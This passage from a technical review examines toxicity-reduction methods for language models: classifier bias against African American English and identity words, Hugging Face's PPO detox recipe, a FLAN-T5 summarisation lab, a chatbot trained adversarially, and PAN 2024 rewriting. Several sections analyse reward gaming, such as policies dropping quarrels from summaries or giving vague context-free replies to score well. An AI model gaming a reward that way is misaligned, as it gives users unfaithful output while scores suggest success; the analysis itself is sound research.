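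Loss can also hide a bias. Suppose a program rejects certain texts almost every time but always accepts them with a probability of at least ε. If p(x) is the original probability of text x, c(x) the probability of accepting it and Z the average acceptance rate, the filtered model writes x with probability

p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z ≥ ε · p(x)

because c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

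increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) · log ε

When ε is one in 100 million and a text has 100 tokens, the bound is 0.18. A filter could remove almost every text about actresses, and the loss on those texts would rise at most about as much as it did on C4's cleanest documents. A large gap in loss between groups is a sign of bias, as Welbl and colleagues put it, but bias can also be present when the gap is small.

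### African American English and identity words

Xu and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium, all using data from Civil Comments: DAPT (further training on non-toxic text), PPLM, choosing the least toxic of ten outputs, and GeDi, which combines GPT-2's next-token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the toxicity data.

They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. For the dialect test, they paired tweets in AAE with equivalents in white-aligned English. They also collected tweets containing identity words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. The shift from comments to tweets can explain part of the increase, but it affects both groups.

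Stronger detoxification widened the gap between AAE and white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE, and the ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi. That figure comes from an extreme setting, but GeDi's default strength was higher than the one in their main comparison and made perplexity almost infinite.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but usually less fluent and less relevant, and it did worse on every measure for AAE prompts. They preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on the others. In one pair of prompts, someone tells a man that he or she may be a virgin. PPLM continued the standard version with an attempt to make the man leave, and the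 AAE version with "in heaven" and a remark about Michigan.

These raters noticed a loss of quality that Welbl and colleagues' raters did not. They compared two texts side by side, which makes small differences easier to see, and half of their prompts were in AAE, a dialect that is rare in training data. But if the crowdworkers didn't know AAE well, their judgements of what suits an AAE prompt may be less reliable.

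### Why the score penalizes the word

The problem starts with the labels. Identity words are unusually common in abusive comments, and raters who don't know African American English (AAE) tend to mistake it for rudeness. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often in AAE. Raters' beliefs also affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language are closer to the ratings of people who score high on a scale of racist beliefs.

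A classifier learns whatever helps it predict these labels. If raters called 30% of the comments with the word "gay" toxic, a classifier that could see only that word would minimize its squared error by predicting 0.3. A real classifier reads the whole sentence, but the word itself can still raise the score (a case of spurious correlation). The invented scores below show what the result might look like.

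| | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Gay men are disgusting. | 0.90 |
| Gay men are welcome here. | 0.35 |
| Everyone is welcome here. | 0.02 |

Removing the abuse lowers the score by 0.55. After that, the only way to lower it much further is to remove the mention of gay men. This would explain why stronger detoxification does more damage, since most of the abuse is already gone and further training pushes the model to avoid mentioning such groups.

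### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The third sentence in the table has a lower score than the second, so any method that optimises the score will favour the third. Output filtering discards texts with bad scores, and reinforcement learning trains the model to stop writing them. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β). If the reward r is one minus toxicity, the two harmless sentences have rewards of 0.65 and 0.98. With β at 0.1, the odds that the model writes the sentence about gay men rather than the other harmless one fall by a factor of exp(3.3), or about 27.

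The KL penalty does little to stop a model from avoiding a particular word. In Welbl and colleagues' original model, 0.7% of the output contained the word "gay". A policy that made such texts a hundred times rarer and changed nothing else would have a divergence of only about 0.007 nats, while Faal and colleagues' target was 18. Even Quark's reversed penalty would be only about 0.025 nats before multiplying by β.

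Reinforcement learning may not do the same amount of damage as strict filtering. Filtering removes most of a model's training text, while a policy starts from a model trained on all of it. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors almost unchanged, so a policy may likewise keep its knowledge of a dialect it rarely writes. Measuring this would require both of the tests Xu and colleagues used, perplexity on human-written AAE and ratings of continuations.

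### Better labels and less biased classifiers

Welbl and colleagues argue that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off. They also defend part of the loss, arguing that a language model has no ethnic identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even where members of the group can. But this defence covers only what a model writes. Xu and colleagues point out that a model also has to understand its users, and that speakers of African American English may have to switch to standard English to get good answers.

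One remedy is to tell raters which dialect a comment is in. They then call fewer AAE texts toxic, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this information can also bring out a rater's prejudices. Another is to train the classifier differently. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal state and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. Faal and colleagues' six-task reward had a similar aim for identity words. Xu and colleagues considered the debiasing methods of 2021 far from perfect.

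### Whether newer classifiers still make these mistakes

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that toxic-bert gives text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as text in standard English. Both Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. used this classifier as their reward. Commercial moderation services have similar faults. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati et al. (2025) sent five million queries to five of them and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, while missing hatred in coded language.

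Newer moderation systems are language models that judge text against a list of harms. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on web sentences that an older filter had flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people, while Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Web text about transgender people may include more pornography, so the gap alone doesn't prove an error. But in a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what these systems flagged. The researchers chose that sample to contain many disagreements, so the figure overstates the usual error rate.

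General-purpose language models are not a safe substitute for human raters. Eighteen of the 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts with slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The systems agreed little with annotators from those groups, and for the n-word, nearly every system's agreement was close to chance or below. However, the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, which can't be determined from the post alone.

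Chance and Chang also tried adding a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Accuracy on reclaimed uses improved mainly because the model gave lower scores overall.

Reward models used to make chatbots helpful and harmless have related problems. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that they gave very low scores to words such as "homosexuals", even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on African American English and often scored it lower. The models also steered conversations towards mainstream English.

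But in *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model scored standard English higher on some topics and AAE higher on others. Tokens found only in AAE scored higher in isolation than tokens found only in standard English, so the bias against whole AAE sentences can't simply be a penalty on particular words. A developer couldn't remove the bias by exempting a list of words or adding a fixed bonus for AAE.

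## A public training recipe and a dialogue summariser: rewards that never see the input

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* explains how to train a model against a toxicity classifier and includes code that anyone can run. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also maintains TRL, the software library the recipe uses. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, teaches a version of the exercise in which the model summarises conversations. The recipe's models only continue prompts, but a summary has to match the conversation. In both cases the reward depends on how hateful the classifier rates the text, and no part of the reward compares the output with the input.

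### Logits as rewards

Small open models rarely write hateful text without provocation. Hugging Face compared four on a sample from RealToxicityPrompts, and the most toxic had an average score of only 0.02. A policy learns little when nearly every sample scores well, so the recipe keeps only prompts with a toxicity above 0.3. The reward comes from a RoBERTa model that Meta trained to recognise hate speech, which Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* defines as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion, gender or ethnic origin.

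For each text the classifier produces two numbers called *logits*, a for "neutral" and b for "toxic". The gap between them determines the probability that the text is neutral:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Hugging Face tried several rewards, including the probability p and the raw logit a, and chose a because training converged more smoothly with it. The table compares p and a, assuming that the two logits are equal and opposite, so that a is half the gap between them.

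| Gap between the logits | Reward: raw logit | Reward: probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.998 |

When the gap goes from 3 to 6, the logit reward doubles but the probability rises by only 0.045, which probably explains the smoother training. If most continuations are already harmless, their probabilities are all close to 1 and give the policy almost nothing to learn from, but their logits still differ.

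The logit's drawback is that it keeps rewarding changes to text that is already harmless. Choosing a different β for the KL penalty doesn't remove this effect. The optimal policy weights each text by exp(r/β), so with the logit reward and β at 0.5, a text with a gap of 3 gains a factor of about 400 over a text with a gap of −3. The probability reward gives the same factor when β is about 0.15. But at these settings, a harmless text with a gap of 6 gains a further factor of 20 over one with a gap of 3 under the logit reward, and only 1.3 under the probability reward.

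A logit also has no upper limit, so Kwa and colleagues' pessimistic case, in which a model earns an enormous reward with almost no drift from the original model, is no longer ruled out.

### The results on 400 samples

Hugging Face tested three models by giving them toxic comments from a Wikipedia dataset and scoring the next 30 tokens. The published results are means and standard deviations over 400 samples. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two means is

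√( (s₁² + s₂²) / 400 )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after training. For GPT-Neo 2.7B these are 0.3178 and 0.2104, which gives a standard error of 0.019. The last column divides each model's fall in toxicity by its standard error.

| | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 5.1 |
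| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.9 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the change in GPT-Neo 2.7B, but it could easily explain the change in GPT-J. If GPT-J's fall of 0.019 is real, a test would need about 1,900 samples per model for the fall to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt might need fewer samples, since some prompts provoke more abuse than others, but this requires the individual scores.

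GPT-J may have improved less because training couldn't change some of its layers. To save memory, Hugging Face had the model share those layers with its frozen copy so that both would fit on one graphics card. Hugging Face suggests sharing fewer layers and using larger batches.

It also warns that large models can collapse if the learning rate is too high, but it does not measure fluency, variety or relevance. A partly collapsed model could therefore score well here. Hugging Face recommends that others check diversity and fairness before using the models.

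### Testing with the training classifier

Hugging Face's toxicity metric defaults to the same RoBERTa classifier that the recipe uses for its reward. Anyone who trains with the recipe and evaluates with the metric's default is testing the model with the classifier used to train it.

A simple model shows what this can hide. Suppose the reward r is the sum of true quality q, meaning freedom from toxicity as people judge it, and an independent error e, both normally distributed. Multiplying each text's probability by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by Var(r)/β and the average quality by Var(q)/β. The genuine share of the improvement is

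Var(q) / Var(r) = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and human judgement. With the correlation of 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found for Perspective on GPT-2's text, only 42% of the measured improvement would be real, but the training classifier would report all of it. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are neither normal nor independent of quality.

However, the recipe's published scores probably don't come from the default classifier. In *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, younesbelkada (2023) published an evaluation script with the same dataset, number of samples and output length. The script loads a classifier that detects whether a Danish text is offensive, according to alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*.

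This doesn't look like a mistake in one line of the script. The script uses a modified copy of the metric, hosted by Hugging Face, which looks for the label "offensive" unless the user chooses another. The Danish model has that label, but the RoBERTa model's labels are "hate" and "nothate", so the script would stop with an error if it used that model with the same settings.

The Hugging Face card happens to include scores from both classifiers for the same two English sentences.

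| | RoBERTa, the default | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| she went to the library | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| he is a douchebag | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish model barely distinguishes the insult from the harmless sentence. Its scores for English may still mean something, since Danes also swear in English online, but nobody has shown how well they track toxicity. If they are the source of the recipe's results, GPT-Neo 2.7B's five standard errors are good evidence that its text changed and weak evidence that it became less toxic. (RL-IF's apparently Danish test classifier may come from here.)

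### The FLAN-T5 lab

DeepLearning.AI's exercise is a lab in its course *Generative AI with Large Language Models*. Fernando (2023) published a complete run with its outputs in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*.

The policy is a version of Google's text-to-text model FLAN-T5 with about 250 million parameters. It was already fine-tuned with supervision on DialogSum, a collection of everyday conversations with human-written summaries. PPO changes only a small set of added parameters, about 1.4% of the total. The reward is the RoBERTa classifier's logit for "nothate". Training lasts for ten steps of 16 conversations each, so the policy writes 160 summaries, one for every fifty conversations in the training set.

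The test uses the same classifier as the reward to measure the average probability of "hate" on 11 conversations. In Fernando's run, this average rose from 0.030 to 0.043, so the model scored as more toxic after detoxification.

Other learners posted their results on the course forum. Chris, in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, reported a larger rise in toxicity, and another learner replied with a similar one. Ryan, in *Feedback on Lab 3*, got an improvement, then ran the lab again and got a worse score. slopez, in *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, reported a fall of about 10%.

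| Run | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando | 0.030 | 0.043 | +46% |
| Chris | 0.027 | 0.044 | +64% |
| Reply to Chris | 0.018 | 0.029 | +56% |
| Ryan, first run | – | – | −20% |
| Ryan, second run | 0.025 | 0.042 | +69% |
| slopez | – | – | −10% |

People are more likely to post when something goes wrong, so these six runs don't establish that the lab usually increases toxicity. The test is also noisy. The "before" scores should all come from the same untrained model on the same conversations, but they range from 0.018 to 0.030 because the model samples new summaries each time. Fernando's rise is only about 0.6 standard errors. There was also little to improve, since almost none of the conversations are hateful.

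### Two faults in the training loop

As Christian explains in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*, the lab's code mistakenly treats the first score in the classifier's output as the score for "nothate" and uses it as the reward. The software sorts the labels by score, so the reward is the larger of the two logits, whichever label it belongs to.

In Christian's example, a toxic text has a logit of −3.16 for "nothate" and 2.82 for "hate". Its reward should be −3.16, but the lab gives it 2.82, nearly as much as the 3.11 for a harmless sentence. The lowest rewards go to texts the classifier is unsure about, and a policy that produces such texts can raise its reward by becoming either more polite or more abusive.

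As another learner pointed out, the mistake matters little here because the classifier accepts nearly all the texts. On prompts chosen for their toxicity, the same code could train a model to be abusive. The Hugging Face recipe avoids the problem by reading the "neutral" logit directly.

The KL penalty doesn't seem to work properly either. The reported divergence in Fernando's run is 29 nats at the first step, when the policy was still an exact copy of the reference model and the true value was therefore zero. The reported values stay between 22 and 38 nats, and the average return, which includes the penalty, is negative at all ten steps. Since the classifier's rewards for this kind of conversation are mostly positive, the penalty apparently outweighed them while measuring something other than drift.

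### What the reward pays for

If these faults were fixed and the run were longer, the policy would learn to raise the reward, but the reward still wouldn't keep summaries faithful to the conversation. In the simplest design, the classifier receives only the summary. The lab instead scores the conversation and summary as one joined text. This doesn't help, because the classifier was trained to recognise hate, not to check whether the summary agrees with the conversation.

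Scoring the conversation as well mainly adds noise. Course staff noted on the forum that a toxic conversation can lower the score of a clean summary. In Fernando's test, rewards for the untrained model's summaries ranged from 0.56 for a quarrel about smoking to 3.15 for a contract negotiation, and the policy has no control over which conversation it gets.

The lab's test sentences show that a more accurate summary can get a lower reward. A summary in which someone tells Tommy that he didn't like a film has a reward of 3.11. If he tells Tommy that it was "terrible, dumb and stupid", the correct reward is −0.69. The second sentence isn't hate speech by the classifier's definition, since a film is not a group of people. It is also the more precise summary if the speaker used those words.

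The invented example below is about a conversation in which Ann calls Ben a lazy idiot for leaving her all the housework, and he walks out.

| Summary | Reward | Is it true? | Does it report the quarrel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann calls Ben a lazy idiot and he walks out. | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ann criticises Ben over the housework and he walks out. | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ann and Ben talk about the housework. | 3.0 | Yes | No |
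| Ann thanks Ben for doing the housework. | 3.2 | No | No |

A user would want the second summary from a detoxified model. Nothing in the reward favours it over the third, and if mentioning criticism lowers the reward even slightly, the policy scores higher by leaving the quarrel out.

Only the KL penalty works against this. Suppose the reference model is six times as likely to write the second summary, which is accurate, as the third, which is vague. With β at 0.2, the difference of 0.5 in reward multiplies the odds of the third by exp(2.5), or about 12, so the trained policy is about twice as likely to write the vague summary as the accurate one. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model rather than to the conversation, so it preserves the reference model's mistakes.

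In one conversation from Fernando's samples, two people come home to an open window and realise that someone has broken in. The untrained model's summary mentions the break-in, though it garbles much of the rest. In the trained model's summary, they decide to open the window and find some items "borrowed", yet the reward rose from 2.14 to 2.34. In another example, posted by slopez, Alice cancels a visit to Mrs Brown because her mother is ill, and the trained model adds that she doesn't want to go. The reward for this summary was about 0.6 higher than for the untrained model's, which was also wrong.

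slopez suspected that the policy was gaming the reward, and so did a learner who started the thread *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*. Chance is a better explanation for these particular summaries. Both models sample freely, so two summaries of the same conversation differ even without training. Of the 20 pairs that Fernando compared, the reward rose in eight and fell in twelve. The examples are evidence that the classifier can prefer an unfaithful summary, but not that ten steps taught the policy to write one.

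### Tests that would catch an omission

The lab includes no test of faithfulness. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It would probably detect a severe collapse, but it could miss a summary that shares most of its words with the human version and still reverses who did what.

An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, is better suited to this. Testing whether the summary follows from the conversation would catch the claim that Ann thanked Ben. It would not catch "Ann and Ben talk about the housework", which is true but leaves out the quarrel. To catch that omission, the lab would have to test whether each statement in the human summary follows from the generated one. DialogSum already includes human summaries, so the lab could do this without new labels.

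The results would need a comparison with the untrained model, whose summaries are often wrong too, and a breakdown by type of conversation. If one conversation in twenty contains a quarrel and the policy learns to omit every quarrel, the average over all conversations would hardly change. Adding a similarity term to the reward, as some work on rewriting comments does, is a more direct remedy.

### A reward that takes the conversation into account

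A classifier can also use the conversation to recognise replies that are toxic only in context. "I completely agree" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to a racist remark. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built ToxDialogDefender, a classifier for such cases, and used it in the reward for BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million parameters.

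Their reward has two stages. Perspective and ToxiGen HateBERT, a classifier for implicit hate, first score the reply without its context. A formula combines them into P, the probability that the reply is toxic:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = −0.99 + 5.46·s + 1.09·t − 2.08·n

Here s is the Perspective score, and t and n are HateBERT's outputs for "toxic" and "non-toxic". If HateBERT's outputs are always 0 or 1, a "toxic" output makes P greater than one half whatever the Perspective score. With a "non-toxic" output, P exceeds one half only if the Perspective score is above about 0.56. A reply that passes this stage goes to ToxDialogDefender together with the conversation. The final reward is −1 if either stage classifies the reply as toxic and +1 otherwise, so the policy gains nothing from making a harmless reply milder, whereas it would with a raw logit.

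Villate-Castillo and colleagues gave the chatbot 1.5 million comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board to find inputs that provoke toxic replies. After supervised fine-tuning, 14.13% of its replies counted as toxic. Replies flagged only by ToxDialogDefender made up 4.64 percentage points of this, so about a third of the flagged replies had passed the check that ignores context.

Some of those are surely false alarms. ToxDialogDefender was wrong on 13% of its test examples, and it judged the roughly 90% of replies that had passed the first stage. If it wrongly flagged one in twenty harmless replies, those errors would account for nearly all of the 4.64 points. It also had trouble with replies that affirm a toxic comment, and catching those is one of the main reasons to include the conversation.

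They then trained the chatbot with PPO, and the table shows three versions. The first number in each label is the percentage of non-toxic data in the training set. DEAM automatically measures whether a reply is coherent in its conversation, and GRUEN measures grammar and redundancy.

| | Toxic replies | DEAM | GRUEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.91% | 0.988 | 0.816 |
| 80/20, most probable reply | 10.89% | 0.990 | 0.825 |
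| 80/20, sampled replies | 4.90% | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| 50/50, most probable reply | 5.87% | 0.991 | 0.847 |

Toxicity fell by up to four fifths with no apparent loss of quality. But the paper names no separate classifier for the test, so these toxicity figures probably come from the same model that provided the reward. It also includes no run without ToxDialogDefender, so we don't know how much context contributed to the fall, even though it changed which replies received a penalty.

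Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained with the RL4LMs library instead of TRL. In their TRL runs, the KL value had become increasingly negative, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. The problem mainly affected text-to-text models. FLAN-T5 is one, so the strange values in the DeepLearning.AI lab may have a related cause.

Most of the learning happened in the first 10 to 20 of 100 training epochs. After that, the chatbot's replies depended less on the user's message, and it often said it wasn't sure what the user was talking about and asked what they meant. ToxDialogDefender receives the conversation but scores only toxicity, so this reply gets the full reward after any message. The quality measures might also miss the problem, because the reply is grammatical and fits many conversations, and because Villate-Castillo and colleagues report the median of each measure, which can stay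 high even if 40% of the replies are poor.

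## Rewriting toxic comments with a reward for non-toxicity alone

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example of a comment to rewrite. The commenter says that "getting my ass kicked" by practice tests taught them not to repeat a mistake, and the clean version only removes "my ass".

PAN, which runs public competitions in text analysis, asked teams in 2024 to rewrite toxic comments as non-toxic ones in nine languages. In *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024) trained their model with PPO, rewarding it only for non-toxicity as scored by a classifier. Human raters judged that 98% of the model's English rewrites kept the original meaning, although the reward did not measure this.

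### Pairs of toxic and clean sentences

The training data came from ParaDetox, which crowd workers built in three steps. Some workers rewrote a toxic sentence politely, or skipped it if they couldn't. Others checked whether the two sentences meant the same thing. In the third step, workers checked whether the rewrite was still offensive. For PAN 2024, the organisers provided 11,939 English and 8,500 Russian sentences for training. They also prepared 1,000 pairs in each of the nine languages, 400 for development and 600 for the test.

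The data are milder than the word "toxic" suggests. Dementieva and colleagues chose sentences with vulgar or profane words and meant to exclude hateful messages that directly insult people or groups. Workers also skipped sentences they couldn't clean up. The remaining sentences are often offensive only in a word or two, and removing those words leaves most of the meaning intact. This makes them an easier test than comments whose whole point is abuse.

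Researchers used reinforcement learning for style transfer before datasets of paired originals and rewrites were common. Without example rewrites, a model has to learn from scores what makes a good rewrite, so the reward has to cover meaning as well as style. In 2019, for example, Hongyu Gong and colleagues combined scores for style, meaning and fluency. ParaDetox pairs toxic comments with human rewrites, so a model can learn from these examples to preserve meaning before reinforcement learning starts.

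### ToxiCleanse RL

Najafi and colleagues call their method ToxiCleanse RL. They started from a variant of Mistral 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on the pairs. They then trained this SFT model with PPO, using a reward of the same form as Faal and colleagues'. The classifier's score r is the "non-toxic" logit from a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and the KL term penalizes drift from the SFT model.

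The paper's introduction promises a reward based on both similarity and toxicity. But the formula it gives for the reward has no similarity term, and the conclusion leaves a similarity reward to future work. (Yu and colleagues later used one.)

Najafi and colleagues don't report the number of training steps, the value of β or how far the policy drifted. They write that the policy, reward model and value model were the same size, but that can't be right if the reward came from the organisers' classifier, as Dementieva and colleagues report. That classifier uses XLM-RoBERTa large, which has only about 560 million parameters.

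### The gain over supervised fine-tuning

PAN's measures differ slightly from those in the ParaDetox example about the mayor. STA is the classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, rather than a pass or fail. PAN replaced the fluency classifier with ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters the rewrite shares with one written by a person. The formula for J is otherwise the same. These are the scores on the development set.

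| | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, SFT | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| English, PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.541 |
| Russian, SFT | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.470 |
| Russian, PPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.499 |

PPO improved J in both languages, but mostly through measures that the reward ignores. In English, STA rose by 1.5%, SIM by 1.7% and ChrF by 2.0%. In Russian, STA did not change at all. This is odd, because the organisers computed STA with the classifier they had provided to the teams, so the test should favour a policy trained on it. (They also offered a smaller version, and Najafi and colleagues may have used that one.)

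Chance could explain much of this. With 400 sentences, the standard error of an average STA near 0.8 can be as large as 0.02, which is more than the English gain of 0.012. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would be less noisy, but the paper doesn't include one, and it has no repeated runs.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the original Mistral 7B's J from 0.37, when Najafi and colleagues only prompted it, to 0.491. That gain is about five times what PPO added to their chosen variant.

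They also fine-tuned that variant on a larger, augmented dataset. Its SIM and ChrF were 0.89 and 0.76, the same as after PPO, but its STA was only 0.70. If PPO started from this version, the reward raised STA by 0.11 without reducing similarity. That would be impressive, but the paper compares PPO with the version that scored 0.796 and doesn't mention a different starting point.

### Why similarity did not fall

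The best policy under this reward multiplies each rewrite's probability under the SFT model by exp(r/β), then rescales. Suppose the SFT model gives the faithful rewrite "This mayor wrecked the bus service" a probability of 0.7 and the bland reply "Thank you for your comment" a probability of 0.001, and the bland reply's logit is 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the odds of the bland reply relative to the faithful rewrite rise by a factor of 1.6, and the faithful rewrite is still more than 400 times as likely. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, and the bland reply becomes about 30 times as likely as the faithful rewrite.

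So the penalty can preserve meaning if the reference model already does and β is large enough. The dialogue summariser's reference model often got the conversation wrong, and keeping the summariser close to it preserved those errors.

A small drift also limits how much similarity can change. If the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is D nats and SIM lies between 0 and 1, then

| average SIM after PPO − average SIM before | ≤ √(D/2)

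This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the divergence between two probability distributions to bound how much they can differ. If STA is treated as pass or fail, and PPO only raised the pass rate from 0.796 to 0.808, the divergence would be about 0.0004 nats, and average similarity could change by at most 0.015 in either direction. PPO surely changed the model more than this minimum, and from 2 nats upwards the bound allows any change in similarity, but such a small improvement in STA doesn't require a large change in what the model writes.

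How much similarity a rewrite loses also depends on the kind of toxicity. PAN's simplest real baseline deletes every word on a list of vulgar terms, and its English rewrites have a SIM of 0.956. When one swear word causes the low logit, deleting it raises the reward and barely affects similarity.

### Nearly equal scores, different human ratings

On the test set, the PPO model had almost the same J in English and Russian. Human raters scored its English rewrites much higher.

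| | English, automatic | English, raters | Russian, automatic | Russian, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 0.788 | 0.955 | 0.779 | 0.916 |
| Similarity | 0.859 | 0.98 | 0.878 | 0.80 |
| ChrF or rated fluency | 0.723 | 0.95 | 0.723 | 0.96 |
| Joint score | 0.504 | 0.889 | 0.508 | 0.704 |

The crowd workers judged 100 test sentences per language. For non-toxicity, they chose whether the original or the rewrite was more offensive. A rewrite got full marks if they chose the original and half marks if they found neither more offensive. For similarity, they said whether the two texts meant the same thing. For fluency, a rewrite only had to be as fluent as the original. Comparing rewrites with the originals makes the human test more lenient than the automatic one, since a rewrite that is still rude can get full marks if the original was ruder.

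Most of the gap between the languages comes from how well the rewrites preserve meaning. With a similarity rating of 0.98, the Russian joint score would have been 0.86. The automatic similarity measure, however, scored Russian slightly higher.

The gap may reflect stricter Russian raters or harder sentences rather than damage to meaning from PPO, because raters also gave the human-written Russian rewrites only 0.83 for similarity, compared with 0.96 for the English ones. The Russian model scored 0.03 lower than the human-written Russian rewrites on similarity and 0.07 lower on non-toxicity.

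The Russian ratings are also noisy. The organisers' baseline, built on the multilingual text-to-text model mT5, and one team's system scored within 0.002 of each other on every automatic measure, so their outputs were probably almost identical. Yet raters gave them joint scores of 0.399 and 0.501.

Najafi and colleagues report second place in English and seventh in Russian. The organisers' published table puts them third in English, at 0.889, behind teams at 0.907 and 0.890. Differences this small mean little with 100 sentences. Both teams ahead of them simply prompted existing models, Kimi and GPT-3.5, with examples. Raters never saw the SFT model's own rewrites, so it is unknown how much PPO added, and the SFT model may have done as well without it.

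### How well the automatic scores rank systems

Dementieva and colleagues list average scores for 17 teams and three baselines. The table shows the Spearman correlation, calculated from those averages, between each automatic measure's ranking of the 20 systems and the raters' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| | English | Russian |
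|---|---|---|
| STA and rated non-toxicity | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SIM and rated similarity | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| ChrF and rated fluency | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| J and the human joint score | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In English, J barely predicts which system people would prefer. For instance, a much smaller BART model that the organisers had fine-tuned on ParaDetox had a J of 0.506, just above the PPO model's 0.504, but raters gave the BART model 0.725 and the PPO model 0.889.

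The deletion baseline has the highest English SIM of all 20 systems but the lowest similarity rating, 0.63. A deletion that barely lowers SIM can still break the statement or change its meaning.

ChrF fails for another reason, which is that it measures how closely a rewrite matches the wording of the human ones. Kimi's rewrites share relatively little of that wording and score only 0.542, yet raters found every one of them at least as fluent as the original comment. Systems that edit lightly score higher but keep more of the commenter's mistakes.

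The Russian correlations look better partly because some systems failed badly, and such failures are easier to detect than differences between good systems. One system had a fluency rating of 0.02, and almost any measure would rank it near the bottom.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) used the same human ratings to study individual rewrites in all nine languages. In every language, PAN's J had a lower correlation with human scores than both of the paper's new combinations. ChrF had almost no relation to rated fluency in English and four other languages. But similarity between the original and the rewrite did better than the paper's alternatives in five languages, so the English result for SIM doesn't hold everywhere.

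The new measures use the original, the rewrite and a human-written version together. XCOMET, a model for judging translations, replaces ChrF. For toxicity, a rewrite scores zero if the classifier finds it more toxic than the original, and gets the full score if it is no more toxic than the human version. This comparison resembles the question the raters answered, and the score agreed with their toxicity judgements better than STA did in every language except English.

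### Preference learning at PAN

The team with the highest automatic scores in 2024, SmurfCat, used preference learning. It fine-tuned mT0-XL, another multilingual text-to-text model, and then applied odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from a preferred output y₊ and a rejected one y₋, but it doesn't need a reference model:

loss = −log π(y₊|x) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y₊) / odds(y₋) ) )

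The odds of an output are p/(1 − p), where p is its average probability per token, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the ordinary supervised training loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred rewrite, whereas DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected rewrites both become less probable.

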